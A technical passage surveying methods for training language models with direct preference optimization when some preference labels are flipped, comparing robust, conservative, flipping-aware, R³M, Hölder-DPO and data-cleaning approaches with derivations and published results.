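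All three losses still favour the fuller summary and differ only in how strongly. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, found the same pattern in simulations with a linear model whose true preferences they had set. Averaged over flip rates from 10% to 40%, the relative error in the estimated parameters was 0.63 for DPO and 0.41 for robust DPO (rDPO). But the angle between the estimated and true directions was 0.383 for both, so rDPO had corrected only the strength of the preferences. A developer could get part of that effect by lowering $\beta$, which lets the model move further from the reference model for the same margin.

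### Why robust DPO pushes harder on wrong labels

The identity $\ell(-h) = \ell(h) + h$ also shortens both formulas. Conservative DPO is the ordinary loss plus $\varepsilon h$, and robust DPO is the ordinary loss minus $\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}h$. Differentiating with respect to $h$ gives the gradient weights:

$$w_{\mathrm{DPO}} = 1-p_\theta, \qquad w_{\mathrm{cDPO}} = 1-p_\theta-\varepsilon, \qquad w_{\mathrm{rDPO}} = 1-p_\theta+\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

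Here $p_\theta$ is again the probability that the model gives to the labelled winner. At $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the correction lowers every weight by 0.20 in cDPO and raises every weight by 0.33 in rDPO:

| Loss | Weight when the labelled winner has 90% | Weight when the labelled winner has 10% | Average push towards the original winner when it has 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.10 | 0.90 | −0.10 |
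| Conservative DPO | −0.10 | 0.70 | −0.22 |
| Robust DPO | 0.43 | 1.23 | 0.10 |

The negative weight for cDPO means that training lowers the model's confidence in a label it already agrees with. Training stops changing the model once the model gives the labelled winner a probability of 80%.

Robust DPO (rDPO) gives labels that look wrong more weight than DPO does. Suppose the model correctly gives one summary a 90% chance of being preferred, but the label has been flipped. rDPO then pushes towards the worse summary with a weight of 1.23, compared with 0.90 for DPO. It also raises the weight of a correct label from 0.10 to 0.43. Because correct labels are four times as common, the net push is towards the better summary.

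The last column of the table averages these pushes over the 80% of labels that are correct and the 20% that are flipped. For rDPO the average is 0.8 × 0.43 − 0.2 × 1.23 = 0.10, the same as DPO would give with no flips. For DPO on flipped labels it is 0.8 × 0.10 − 0.2 × 0.90 = −0.10, so training pushes the model back below 90%. Over many flips, rDPO therefore matches DPO on clean labels on average, but each wrong label does more harm than it would under DPO. An attacker who chooses which labels to flip can exploit those larger weights.

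The cancellation gets more delicate as the flip rate rises. At 40% flips, rDPO adds 2 to every weight, so the weights in the table would be 2.10 and 2.90. Training then depends on the small difference between large, nearly equal pushes in opposite directions.

### The error bound and the extra labels

Chowdhury and colleagues prove a bound on how far a model trained with rDPO falls short of the best possible model. They measure the shortfall as the difference in average true reward, which with high probability is at most of the order

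$$\frac{\sqrt{\kappa}}{\gamma\,\beta\,(1-2\varepsilon)}\,\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of preference pairs and $d$ the number of parameters. The proof assumes the following:

- Preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, and each label flips independently with the same known probability, below one half.
- The language model is log-linear: apart from a normalizing constant, the log-probability of an answer is a weighted sum of $d$ fixed features. This corresponds to training only the last layer of a network.
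- The reference model's answers vary enough in every direction of the feature space. The number $\kappa$ measures this coverage and grows as it gets worse.
- Parameters and features are bounded, which limits the size of the margins. The constant $\gamma$ is the smallest slope of the logistic function within that limit.

The flip rate enters only through $1-2\varepsilon$. To bring the shortfall below a target $\Delta$, set the expression equal to $\Delta$ and solve for $n$:

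$$n \approx \frac{\kappa\, d}{\Delta^2\gamma^2\beta^2(1-2\varepsilon)^2}$$

For clean labels, the same formula applies with $\varepsilon = 0$. The ratio of the two is again $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, which is about 1.6 when 10% of labels are flipped and 6.3 when 30% are.

The beach example shows where the square comes from. Subtracting $\varepsilon$ from the observed share and dividing by $1-2\varepsilon$ recovers the original share of votes for the fuller summary, but the division also magnifies the sampling error. With 100 clean labels, an estimate of the 70% has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. With 100 labels and a 20% flip rate, the observed 62% has a standard error of 4.9 points, and dividing by 0.6 raises it to 8.1. Sampling error shrinks only with the square root of the number of labels, so reaching 4.6 points again takes about 310 labels. The factor $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$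 alone gives 280. The others are needed because 62% is closer to an even split than 70%, which makes its sampling error larger.

So rDPO corrects the average but can't restore the information that flips destroy. Whether the additional labels are worth buying depends on their price.

The bound gives less assurance for real language models. The constant $1/\gamma$ is 4 if margins must stay near zero but about 150 if they can reach 5, and the required number of labels grows with its square. Chowdhury and colleagues extend the estimate to neural networks in which all layers can change, but the error bound then contains a term that more labels can't reduce to zero. The result is also only an upper bound on the error, so it doesn't prove that rDPO beats ordinary DPO on the same flipped data.

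### Early tests on small models

Chowdhury and colleagues first tested their loss on IMDb film reviews. They gave GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI language model, the first 20 tokens of a review and trained it to continue with positive sentiment. A separate sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. The researchers generated four continuations per opening, paired them, and kept only pairs with a clear difference in reward. They trained on 10,000 pairs after flipping 40% of the labels at random.

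After 1,000 steps, the mean reward was 0.99 for rDPO, 0.88 for DPO and 0.83 for cDPO. DPO trained on unflipped labels also reached 0.99. rDPO reached 0.99 at step 200 and stayed there, while DPO fell from 0.93 to 0.72 at step 400 before partly recovering. In a parallel test with a reward model and reinforcement learning, the ordinary loss gave a mean reward of 0.78, the conservative loss 0.87 and the robust loss 0.94. Smoothing therefore helped the reward model, although it hurt DPO on the same task.

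The task was easy, which helps explain this striking result at such a high flip rate. By the formula above, 10,000 labels with 40% flips carry about as much information as 400 clean ones. If that was enough to match training on 10,000 clean labels, the model needed few labels to learn what positive sentiment looks like. The model also had little opportunity to memorize the flipped pairs, because with 16 pairs per batch, it saw each pair fewer than twice on average in 1,000 steps.

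The second test used Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset without added label flips. Since the true error rate was unknown, the researchers tried values of $\varepsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.4 and found that 0.1 gave the best accuracy on a subset of the test data. They compared each model's answers with the dataset's preferred answers and reported the percentage improvement in win rate over the model before preference training. For GPT-2 Large, with a Llama 2 model as judge, the improvement was 24.3% with rDPO, 22.2% with DPO and 18.3% with cDPO. For Llama-2-7B, with GPT-4 as judge, it was 51.2% with rDPO, 45.8% with DPO and 39.2% with cDPO.

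The ranking is the same for both models, but the comparison somewhat favours rDPO. The researchers picked the best of four settings for rDPO and reused that setting for cDPO, which might have done better with a different one.

### How later comparisons rank the losses

Luo and colleagues ran a test that fits the theory closely. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs with 10%, 20% or 30% random flips, and gave cDPO and rDPO the true rate. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, a simulated flipping model gave each pair a flip probability based on features such as answer length, and the researchers flipped the pairs that scored above a threshold. They used UltraFeedback and HH_Golden, a dataset with a larger gap between preferred and rejected answers. The table gives win rates in percent, averaged over the flip rates in each test:

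| Test | Flips | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues: Qwen2.5-1.5B, UltraFeedback | random, 10–30% | 40.7 | 36.8 | 45.3 |
| Xu and colleagues: Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback | pair-dependent, 10–40% | 61.4 | 66.9 | 56.8 |
| Xu and colleagues: Pythia-1B, HH_Golden | pair-dependent, 10–40% | 28.0 | 51.5 | 62.1 |
| Xu and colleagues: Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | pair-dependent, 20% and 40% | 59.5 | 60.3 | 57.8 |
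| Xu and colleagues: Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | pair-dependent, 20% and 40% | 40.6 | 41.2 | 40.7 |

The absolute scores in the first row can't be compared with those in the other rows because the opponents differed. Luo and colleagues used a model trained by DPO on the unflipped labels, and Xu and colleagues used the model before preference training.

When labels were flipped at random and the true flip rate was known, rDPO did best, followed by DPO and then cDPO, the same order that Chowdhury and colleagues found. rDPO's lead over DPO grew from 3.5 points at 10% flips to 5.5 at 30%, but its win rate still fell from 49.4% to 40.0%. That is roughly the drop one would expect, since 19,852 labels with 30% flips carry only about as much information as 3,200 clean ones. Newer methods that judge each pair separately averaged about 54% in the same test, so even correcting with the exact flip rate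 left much room for improvement.

When the chance of a flip depends on the pair, the methods have no consistent ranking. On UltraFeedback, rDPO did worse than ordinary DPO with Pythia-1B and Llama-3.1-8B, but on HH_Golden it had the highest average of the three methods. Xu and colleagues' procedure tends to flip pairs of the same kind together, so those pairs have no correct majority for the larger weights to amplify. The figures also vary for reasons unrelated to the loss. With Pythia-1B on UltraFeedback, DPO's win rate rose from 56% to 65% when the flip rate went from 20% to 30%.

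Higher accuracy didn't guarantee better answers either. In the same UltraFeedback test at 10% flips, rDPO ranked 65.9% of held-out pairs correctly, against 62.6% for cDPO, but its win rate was 11 points lower. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) describes a toy problem with 100 possible actions in which cDPO fitted the data accurately but gave the highest probability to a low-reward action, because the training data had a peak there. DPO put more probability on high-reward actions. Neither correction was designed to ensure that a model that predicts people's choices well also generates the best answers.

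Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, report much worse results for a method they call rDPO. Its win rate against DPO trained on clean data fell from 49% with 5% of labels flipped to 27% with 30% flipped. But in their list of baselines they credit rDPO to a different paper from 2024, so these may not be results for Chowdhury and colleagues' loss.

### Estimating the flip rate

Outside simulations, someone has to supply $\varepsilon$, which can't be worked out from the labels on a single pair. If 62% of them favour the fuller summary, the original share could be 62% with no flips, 70% with 20% flips or 80% with 30% flips. Very clear pairs are more informative. If readers should be unanimous on such pairs but agreement among the labels never exceeds 80%, the flip rate is probably about 20%. However, most datasets have too few labels per pair to show this limit.

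Another option is to have experts relabel a sample. *Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences* describes existing loss-based methods as relying on a clean validation set of this kind. Checking 400 pairs would estimate a 20% flip rate to within about four percentage points, if every disagreement with the expert were an error. But some disagreements are honest differences of judgment. Two careful readers differ 42% of the time on the beach summaries, and entering 0.42 as the flip rate would make the model far more confident than its readers.

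Chowdhury and colleagues choose the flip rate by trying several values and comparing accuracy on held-out labels. This can work even when some of those labels are flipped. If a model agrees with a share $a$ of the original labels, its accuracy on uniformly flipped labels is $\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)a$. Flipping therefore lowers the accuracy of any good model but doesn't change the order of the candidates. However, the method finds the setting that ranks pairs best, which may not be the true flip rate. This may be why it chose 0.1 for HH-RLHF, where researchers and crowdworkers had disagreed on 37% of comparisons. If annotators share a mistake, such as preferring answers with dead links, the held-out labels contain it too, and a model that learns it scores higher.

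### When the model can memorize the labels

Even with the correct flip rate, robust DPO (rDPO) has a problem when the model can fit every label separately. The ordinary DPO loss can't fall below zero, but rDPO subtracts a multiple of the margin, so its loss on a single pair has no minimum. At $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the loss is about −1 at a margin of 3, −10 at a margin of 30 and −100 at a margin of 300. The gradient weight never drops below $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which is 0.33 here, however large the margin already is.

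This is consistent with the proof that the average loss equals the clean one, because the proof averages over all the ways the labels could have been flipped while the model stays fixed. A real dataset contains one set of flips, usually with one label per pair, and training fits the model to those labels. If the model can give every pair its own margin, training can lower the loss without limit by widening the margin in favour of each labelled winner, including the wrong ones, because there is no second label on the pair to offset the first.

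Chowdhury and colleagues exclude this case by assuming bounded margins. In practice, a developer can train for only one or two passes over the data, limit the size of the margins, or stop early based on performance on held-out pairs. Conservative DPO is safer here despite its bias, because it stops raising the model's confidence in a memorized label at 80% and lowers it above that level.

The exact loss from which Chowdhury and colleagues derived cDPO avoids the problem in another way:

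$$-\log\big[(1-\varepsilon)\,p_\theta + \varepsilon\,(1-p_\theta)\big]$$

This loss is a biased estimate of the clean loss, but with the correct $\varepsilon$ and enough data, it is minimized at the original preferences. It also can't fall below $-\log(1-\varepsilon)$, which is 0.22 at 20% flips. A model with enough capacity can still memorize wrong labels, but the gradient towards them shrinks as it does. In Luo and colleagues' simulations with random flips, a classical estimator of this type had a relative error of 0.385, slightly lower than rDPO's 0.406. Xu and colleagues build their method on the same formula but replace the single flip rate with a separate estimate for each pair.

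## Judging individual labels when the error rate is unknown

Conservative and robust DPO shift every gradient weight by the same amount, even though a label that contradicts the rest of the dataset is more likely to have been flipped. Suppose the model gives the fuller beach summary a 90% chance of being preferred, annotators flip 20% of labels, and one label favours the thinner summary. The probability that the reader preferred the thinner summary and the label is intact is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The probability that the reader preferred the fuller one and the label was flipped is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The chance that this label is a flip is therefore 0.18/0.26, or 69%. For a label that favours the fuller summary, the chance is less than 3%.

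Some methods use this kind of reasoning to give less weight to suspect labels during training. Others remove or correct suspect labels first and then train as usual. Both kinds need numbers like the 90% and the 20%, and the methods differ mainly in where they get them.

### Flipping-aware DPO

Xu and colleagues call their method flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO). It uses the exact loss from the end of the previous section, with a separate flip probability $\varepsilon_i$ for each pair $i$. The gradient weight is then

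$$w_{\mathrm{FA}} = \frac{(1-2\varepsilon_i)\,p_\theta}{(1-2\varepsilon_i)\,p_\theta + \varepsilon_i}\,(1-p_\theta)$$

At $\varepsilon_i = 0.2$, the weight is 0.07 when the model gives the labelled winner a probability of 0.9, and 0.21 when that probability is 0.1. Ordinary DPO would use weights of 0.10 and 0.90. So a label that agrees with the model's prediction keeps most of its weight, while one that contradicts it keeps less than a quarter. If $\varepsilon_i$ is one half, the pair has no effect. Above one half, the weight turns negative and training pushes the model towards the labelled loser.

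A logistic regression supplies the flip probability:

$$\varepsilon_i = \sigma(\omega \cdot f_i + \omega_0)$$

The features $f_i$ are based on answer length, perplexity (how improbable the wording is under the model) and implicit reward. For each, the regression receives the average over the two answers and the size of the difference between them, which for implicit reward is called the reward margin. The regression can learn that annotators often make mistakes on long answers with similar rewards. But because none of the features changes when the two answers swap places, it can't learn that a particular label names the wrong winner, and that part of the judgement comes from $p_\theta$.

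Training has to find the regression and the language model together:

1. In the warm-up, the developer trains the language model with ordinary DPO.
2. The developer then freezes the language model and fits the regression for a number of batches.
3. Next, the developer freezes the regression and trains the language model on the flipping-aware loss for a number of batches.
4. Steps 2 and 3 alternate until the end of training.

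Xu and colleagues justify the warm-up by noting that neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorize individual wrong labels. Another reason is mathematical, since the loss doesn't change if $p_\theta$ becomes $1-p_\theta$ and $\varepsilon_i$ becomes $1-\varepsilon_i$. A model with all its preferences reversed would therefore explain the dataset equally well, provided the regression treated most of the labels as flipped. Training avoids that solution only because of where it starts.

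The warm-up made a large difference. On HH_Golden with 20% of labels flipped, one training schedule reached 98.4% accuracy and an 82.9% win rate with the warm-up, but only 77.0% and 53.2% without it. The proof that the regression converges to the right parameters also assumes that the language model already predicts the true preferences exactly.

The results with 40% of labels flipped are impressive (all figures are percentages):

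| Model and dataset | Accuracy, DPO | Accuracy, FA-DPO | Win rate, DPO | Win rate, FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback | 51.9 | 70.8 | 64.4 | 69.8 |
| Pythia-1B, HH_Golden | 58.6 | 98.8 | 26.9 | 78.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | 65.0 | 78.9 | 56.1 | 68.5 |
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 62.1 | 78.5 | 35.4 | 59.0 |

The results are almost too good to be plausible. With Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy was 78.8% at 20% flips and 78.9% at 40%, so doubling the number of wrong labels did not lower accuracy. If the flips had been random, going from 20% to 40% would have cut the effective size of the dataset to a ninth.

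The way the researchers made the flips explains this. They flipped every pair that scored above a threshold, so a method that learns this rule can undo the flips without losing any information. The scores came from a logistic model on the same kinds of features, and FA-DPO fits a rule of exactly this form.

Xu and colleagues made the task harder by giving the fitted regression only the length features, though the simulated rule could also use the others. The regression's estimates still matched the true flip probabilities closely, which suggests that the simulated rule depended largely on length. When real annotators misclick or get distracted, much of the error is presumably random, and no regression on features of the text can predict it.

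### Wrong labels as rare outliers

R³M, the method of Bukharin and colleagues, does without a theory of why annotators err. It starts from the disturbance $\delta_i$ that shifts the reward gap of a pair. If training could choose these disturbances freely, it could explain away any label. So R³M charges for them:

$$\min_{\theta,\,\delta}\; \sum_i \Big[-\log\sigma(h_i+\delta_i) + \lambda\,|\delta_i|\Big]$$

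Here $h_i$ is the model's margin in favour of the labelled winner. The term $\lambda|\delta_i|$ is an L1 penalty, which statisticians use when they expect most values in a long list to be exactly zero. Using it here assumes that wrong labels are rare.

For a fixed model, the best disturbance has a simple formula:

$$\delta_i = \max\{\log(1/\lambda - 1) - h_i,\; 0\}$$

A pair gets a disturbance only if the model gives its labelled winner a probability below $1-\lambda$, and the disturbance then makes up exactly the shortfall. Putting this value back into the gradient shows what R³M does to the weights:

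$$w_{\mathrm{R^3M}} = \min(1-p_\theta,\; \lambda)$$

So R³M amounts to DPO with a cap on the weight of any one label in training. With $\lambda = 0.3$, a label to which the model assigns a 90% probability keeps its weight of 0.10, while the weight of a label assigned a 10% probability falls from 0.90 to 0.30. The extra computation is negligible.

Bukharin and colleagues also prove a guarantee. For a finite number of prompts and answers, the squared error in the learned rewards is at most of the order

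$$\frac{s + |\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|}{n}$$

where $s$ is the number of disturbed pairs, $|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|$ the number of combinations of prompt and answer, and $n$ the number of labels. As long as $s$ is no larger than the number of combinations, the error shrinks as fast as it would with clean data.

But the theorem sets the penalty at $1/n$ on a loss averaged over $n$ pairs, which corresponds to $\lambda = 1$ in the formulas above. At that value every disturbance is zero and the cap has no effect. R³M is then the same as ordinary training with bounded rewards, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer R³M.

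The evidence for R³M is therefore experimental. The researchers trained simulated robots on preference labels and measured each robot's return as a share of the best achievable. R³M helped a good deal when labels became more random on pairs with similar rewards. At a medium setting, the four-legged "Ant" earned 85% with R³M and 67% with the ordinary loss. In a harsher test, the researchers flipped the labels on pairs with the largest true difference in reward. With about 6% of labels flipped, Ant earned 92% with R³M and 88% with the ordinary loss. With about 25% flipped, it earned 26% with R³M and 21% with the ordinary loss.

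Gao and colleagues found that a language model loses little performance when a quarter of its labels are wrong at random. Errors on the clearest pairs seem to do much more harm than random ones, and capping the weights seems to undo only a little of that harm, though robots and language models are hard to compare.

For language, the researchers applied R³M to Llama-2 7B. It assigned a disturbance to 1.2% of pairs in HH-RLHF and 10.8% in TL;DR. These percentages aren't error rates, since a developer can raise or lower them by changing $\lambda$. Anthropic's Claude 3 agreed less often with the labels of those pairs than with the labels of the others. R³M also beat DPO on both datasets when the researchers flipped a random share of the labels.

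### Labels too implausible to count

Under R³M, an absurd label still influences training with a weight of $\lambda$, no matter how absurd it is. In *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025) argue that such a label should have no influence. They borrow the redescending property from robust statistics.

Let $\theta^*(\varepsilon)$ be the parameters that training would reach if a share $\varepsilon$ of the data consisted of flipped pairs. The influence function measures how fast these parameters move as the first flipped pairs enter a clean dataset:

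$$\mathrm{IF} = \left|\frac{\partial \theta^*(\varepsilon)}{\partial \varepsilon}\right|_{\varepsilon=0}$$

A loss is redescending if

$$\lim_{\hat r_\theta(x,\,y_l)\to\infty} \mathrm{IF} = 0$$

where $y_l$ is the labelled loser of a flipped pair, and so in truth the better answer. As its implicit reward grows, the label becomes more and more implausible, and its influence has to fall to zero.

Fujisawa and colleagues prove that DPO, conservative DPO, robust DPO and two other variants fail this test. With DPO, for example, a label's weight approaches 1 as the label becomes less and less plausible. FA-DPO, which came out several months later, passes as long as the estimated flip probability stays above zero.

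Their own method, Hölder-DPO, minimises the average over all pairs of

$$-(1+\gamma)\,p_\theta^{\,\gamma} + \gamma\,p_\theta^{\,1+\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ is a setting that the developer chooses. Differentiating with respect to the margin gives a weight of $\gamma(1+\gamma)\,p_\theta^{\,\gamma}(1-p_\theta)^2$. At the default, $\gamma = 2$, this is $6\,p_\theta^2(1-p_\theta)^2$. The columns of this table show the probability that the model gives to the labelled winner:

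| Loss | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| R³M with λ = 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| FA-DPO with ε = 0.2 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Hölder-DPO with γ = 2 | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.0006 |

Only the relative sizes of the values within each row matter, because changing the learning rate can rescale the whole row. Hölder-DPO training relies mostly on pairs for which the model's probability is near 50%. A label that the model gives a 10% probability counts no more than one it gives 90%.

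The method also estimates how many labels are wrong without any trusted labels to check against. The estimate simplifies to

$$\hat\varepsilon = 1 - \frac{\overline{p}\;\cdot\;\overline{p^{\,\gamma}}}{\overline{p^{\,1+\gamma}}}$$

where the bars stand for averages of the model's probabilities over the dataset. If the trained model gives every wrong label a probability of zero and every right label the same positive probability, the formula returns exactly the share of wrong labels. In general, it measures how unequal the probabilities are.

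Honest disagreement also makes them unequal. Suppose every pair in a dataset is like the beach summaries and nobody flips any labels. A model that predicts readers perfectly will give 70% of the labels a probability of 0.7 and the other 30% a probability of 0.3, and the formula will put the share of wrong labels at 14%. Fujisawa and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the true model gives flipped labels almost no probability.

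In their experiments, the results depended heavily on that assumption. They flipped up to 40% of the labels in Golden HH (the HH_Golden of Xu and colleagues), a version of HH-RLHF in which GPT-4 had rewritten weak answers. There, they estimated the error rate and identified individual flips almost perfectly. On the film-review task that Chowdhury and colleagues had used, the estimates were accurate up to 20% flips and then levelled off. At 40%, the estimate was 24% with $\gamma = 2$, 41% with $\gamma = 6$ and 44% with $\gamma = 8$. Someone who doesn't know the true rate can't tell which setting gives the most accurate estimate.

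Training was less sensitive to $\gamma$. On the film reviews with 40% of labels flipped, the average reward stayed between 0.94 and 0.96 for every $\gamma$ from 2 to 8. On multilingual conversations, also with 40% of labels flipped, an 8-billion-parameter model had a win rate of 63% with Hölder-DPO, 58% with DPO and 57% with robust DPO.

Hölder-DPO estimates that about 25% of the original HH-RLHF labels are wrong. That agrees with the error rate other papers cite, but R³M singled out only 1.2% of the pairs in the same dataset. When Fujisawa and colleagues looked at the pairs Hölder-DPO had marked for removal, they found many prompts that a model ought to refuse, followed by two answers that both supplied the harmful information. The label on such a pair may be arbitrary, but swapping it wouldn't correct it.

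### Annotators, ranges and tokens

*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) estimates a reliability $\eta_k$ for each annotator $k$ using expectation-maximization, which alternates between two steps. The first step uses the model's current prediction and the annotator's reliability to calculate the probability that each label is correct, as in the beach calculation at the start of this section. The second trains the model with these probabilities as weights and sets each annotator's reliability to the average probability for their labels. The gradient weight is identical to that of FA-DPO with $\varepsilon_i = 1-\eta_k$, so the two methods differ only in whether the flip probability depends on the annotator or on the text.

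RE-PO is best suited to datasets that record who supplied each label. Without those records, it has to treat all labels as the work of one person and estimate a single flip rate. On MultiPref, which has such records for 227 annotators, RE-PO raised Llama-3-8B's win rate from 39% to 44%. In a controlled test, its reliability estimates stayed close to the true values as the researchers flipped more labels.

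ROPO, a method from 2024, repeatedly trains the model and uses it to sort the data. According to Cao and colleagues, it uses a noise-tolerant loss, gives the most uncertain pairs less weight or discards them, and needs no outside model. When Xu and colleagues tested it on HH_Golden with 10% of labels flipped, its win rate was 81%, close to FA-DPO's 89%. With 40% flipped, its win rate was 49%, compared with 79% for FA-DPO.

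DPO-PRO, from 2025, allows for error in the preference probability recorded for each pair and trains the model against the worst case, without trying to identify wrong labels. If the probability can be off by up to $c$, the worst case adds $c\,|h|$ to the loss, where $h$ is the margin. This term penalizes confidence in either direction, even when it is justified.

*PORT* weights individual tokens, because a rejected answer can be mostly sound and a preferred one can contain a mistake. It ranks the probabilities of all tokens in a batch and compares the two answers position by position. If the rejected answer's token ranks far above the preferred answer's token, that position gets a lower weight. This is a rather weak sign of label errors, since the tenth token of one answer may be unrelated to the tenth token of the other. The adjustment is also mild, because at the recommended settings the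 largest possible weight is only 1.8 times the smallest.

The results are still good. With 30% of labels flipped at random in AlpacaFarm, a dataset of general instructions, LLaMA2-7B had a win rate of 56.8% with DPO, 62.1% with robust DPO, 64.8% with SamS (which selects pairs during training) and 67.6% with PORT. With the newer Qwen3-4B, the win rate was just under 54% with both SamS and PORT, and 46% with DPO.

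### Cleaning the data before training

Cleaning is practical because a developer can inspect the cleaned data and then use any training method on it. The simplest form removes the pairs with the least certain labels. Such a filter helped only against pair-dependent errors, and the simulated annotators of Gao and colleagues show why. In the pair-dependent setting that produces 20% errors on summaries, annotators are wrong 36% of the time when the two rewards differ by 0.5, but only 3% of the time when they differ by 3, so dropping the close pairs lowers the error rate. With uniform flips, 20% of the labels are wrong among close and distant pairs alike, so the filter removes four correct labels for every wrong one and leaves the error rate unchanged.

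Finding uniform flips takes some other evidence about which answer is better. *Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences* gets it from a small set of trusted labels, about 50 pairs. The researchers train a separate language model on those pairs and calculate a score for every pair in the noisy dataset:

$$\mathrm{PPLDiff} = \log \mathrm{PPL}(x, y_w) - \log \mathrm{PPL}(x, y_l)$$

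Perplexity (PPL) is low for text that a model is likely to write. A high score means the model finds the labelled winner less likely than the labelled loser, so the label is suspect. Before the model is trained on the trusted pairs, the scores of right and wrong labels form a single cluster around zero. Afterwards they form two overlapping bell curves, one for right labels and one for wrong, centred at equal distances on either side of zero.

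At first the two curves overlap too much to be useful, so the researchers separate them over several rounds. In each round, they retrain the separate model on the trusted pairs plus the noisy dataset's lowest-scoring pairs with their labels unchanged and its highest-scoring pairs with their labels swapped. After the last round, they swap every label whose score is above the point where the curves cross.

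If 20% of labels are wrong and the centres of the two curves each lie one standard deviation from zero, the best cut-off still leaves 11% of labels wrong after correction, compared with less than 2% when the centres lie two standard deviations from zero. In tests with Llama2-7B on Golden HH, with 10% to 40% of labels flipped at random, training on the corrected data gave better accuracy than training on the uncorrected data with DPO, conservative DPO or robust DPO.

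However, Golden HH is a favourable test for both this method and Hölder-DPO. GPT-4 wrote the preferred answers, so a detector can do well by recognising GPT-4's style, even if it is otherwise poor at distinguishing good answers from bad ones.

Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 cleaning methods on ordinary datasets with no added flips, in a benchmark called PrefCleanBench. Two of the methods ask GPT-4o to score both answers. Six rely on reward models, either trained on the dataset itself or taken from a public ranking. The other five use rules of thumb, such as keeping only prompts with many different topic tags. After cleaning, Yeh and Li trained Llama3-8B with DPO and had a separate reward model score its answers. These are the average scores for some of the methods:

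| Cleaning method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Majority of six reward models, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority of six reward models, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| GPT-4o, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o, flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Keep only prompts with many tags | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

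Removing the pairs whose labels a majority of reward models disagreed with gave the highest score on all four datasets. But cleaning did not reliably raise the score. The 13 methods raised it in 22 of 52 cases across the four datasets, even though Yeh and Li tried four cut-offs for some methods and reported the best one.

Removing suspect pairs usually worked better than flipping their labels, partly because flipping makes the correct labels among them wrong. If 60% of the suspect labels are wrong, flipping all of them leaves 40% wrong, and labels with that error rate carry only 4% as much information as clean ones. If fewer than half are wrong, flipping increases the number of wrong labels.

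Yeh and Li also read 50 of the HelpSteer2 pairs whose labels conflicted with the reward models' scores. Many of the prompts were greetings, vague questions or requests to describe products without any information about them. Neither answer to such a prompt is much good, so flipping the label doesn't help. Flipping worked in the perplexity experiments because the researchers had flipped those labels themselves, so flipping them back was certain to correct them.

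It is less clear that the winning method succeeded by finding wrong labels. The judge in the table is a reward model, and it may favor the same kinds of answers as the six reward models used to clean the data. When GPT-4o compared the answers with those of a model trained on the uncleaned data, majority voting did best only on HelpSteer2. On HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, the best method was to keep the 6,000 prompts with the most tags, without using the labels.

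On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing the pairs whose labels conflicted with all six reward models lowered the score from 6.32 to 3.27, while removing the larger set whose labels conflicted with a majority raised it to 8.48. It's hard to see how label errors alone could produce both results. Yeh and Li acknowledge that, without known correct labels, they can't tell how many good labels each method discards.

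Cleaning can also be combined with the discounting methods. Fujisawa and colleagues used Hölder-DPO to find and remove suspect pairs in HH-RLHF, which improved the win rate of every training method they tried. Ordinary DPO on the cleaned data did better than Hölder-DPO on the original data. In Yeh and Li's experiments, majority voting also improved robust DPO's score on all four datasets.

### Telling an error from a hard or unusual pair

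A surprising label may be a mistake, or it may be useful evidence that the model is wrong. Suppose a model has learned to prefer confident answers, and a careful expert marks a hesitant but correct answer as better. If the model gives that answer a 10% chance of being preferred, FA-DPO with $\varepsilon_i = 0.2$ cuts the weight of the expert's label from 0.90 to 0.21, just as it would for a misclick. The pair alone doesn't distinguish the two cases, so every method needs other information to tell them apart.

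FA-DPO, R³M, Hölder-DPO, RE-PO, ROPO and PORT all use the model being trained to judge individual labels. This works if the model is roughly right to begin with. Cao and colleagues warn that if the starting model is badly misaligned, RE-PO could assign high confidence to wrong labels and fail to correct the data. They did not see this happen, but they started from models already trained to follow instructions.

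The analysis in *PORT* shows that when every label has the same chance of being flipped, and that chance is below 50%, discounting does more harm than good at the very start of training. The model doesn't yet favour either answer, so the discount removes more correct signal than error. Discounting begins to help once the model clearly separates the two answers in most correctly labelled pairs.

One of PORT's experiments compared easy and hard pairs. The researchers split 128 pairs from HH-RLHF by how clearly the untrained model already favoured the preferred answer. A reward model agreed with the dataset's label on 83% of the clear half and 59% of the unclear half. With DPO, the training loss fell equally fast on both halves, while with PORT it fell much more slowly on the unclear half. The researchers count this as a success because the unclear half contains more doubtful labels. But if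 the reward model is right, most labels in that half were correct, and the model trained with PORT learned less from those too.

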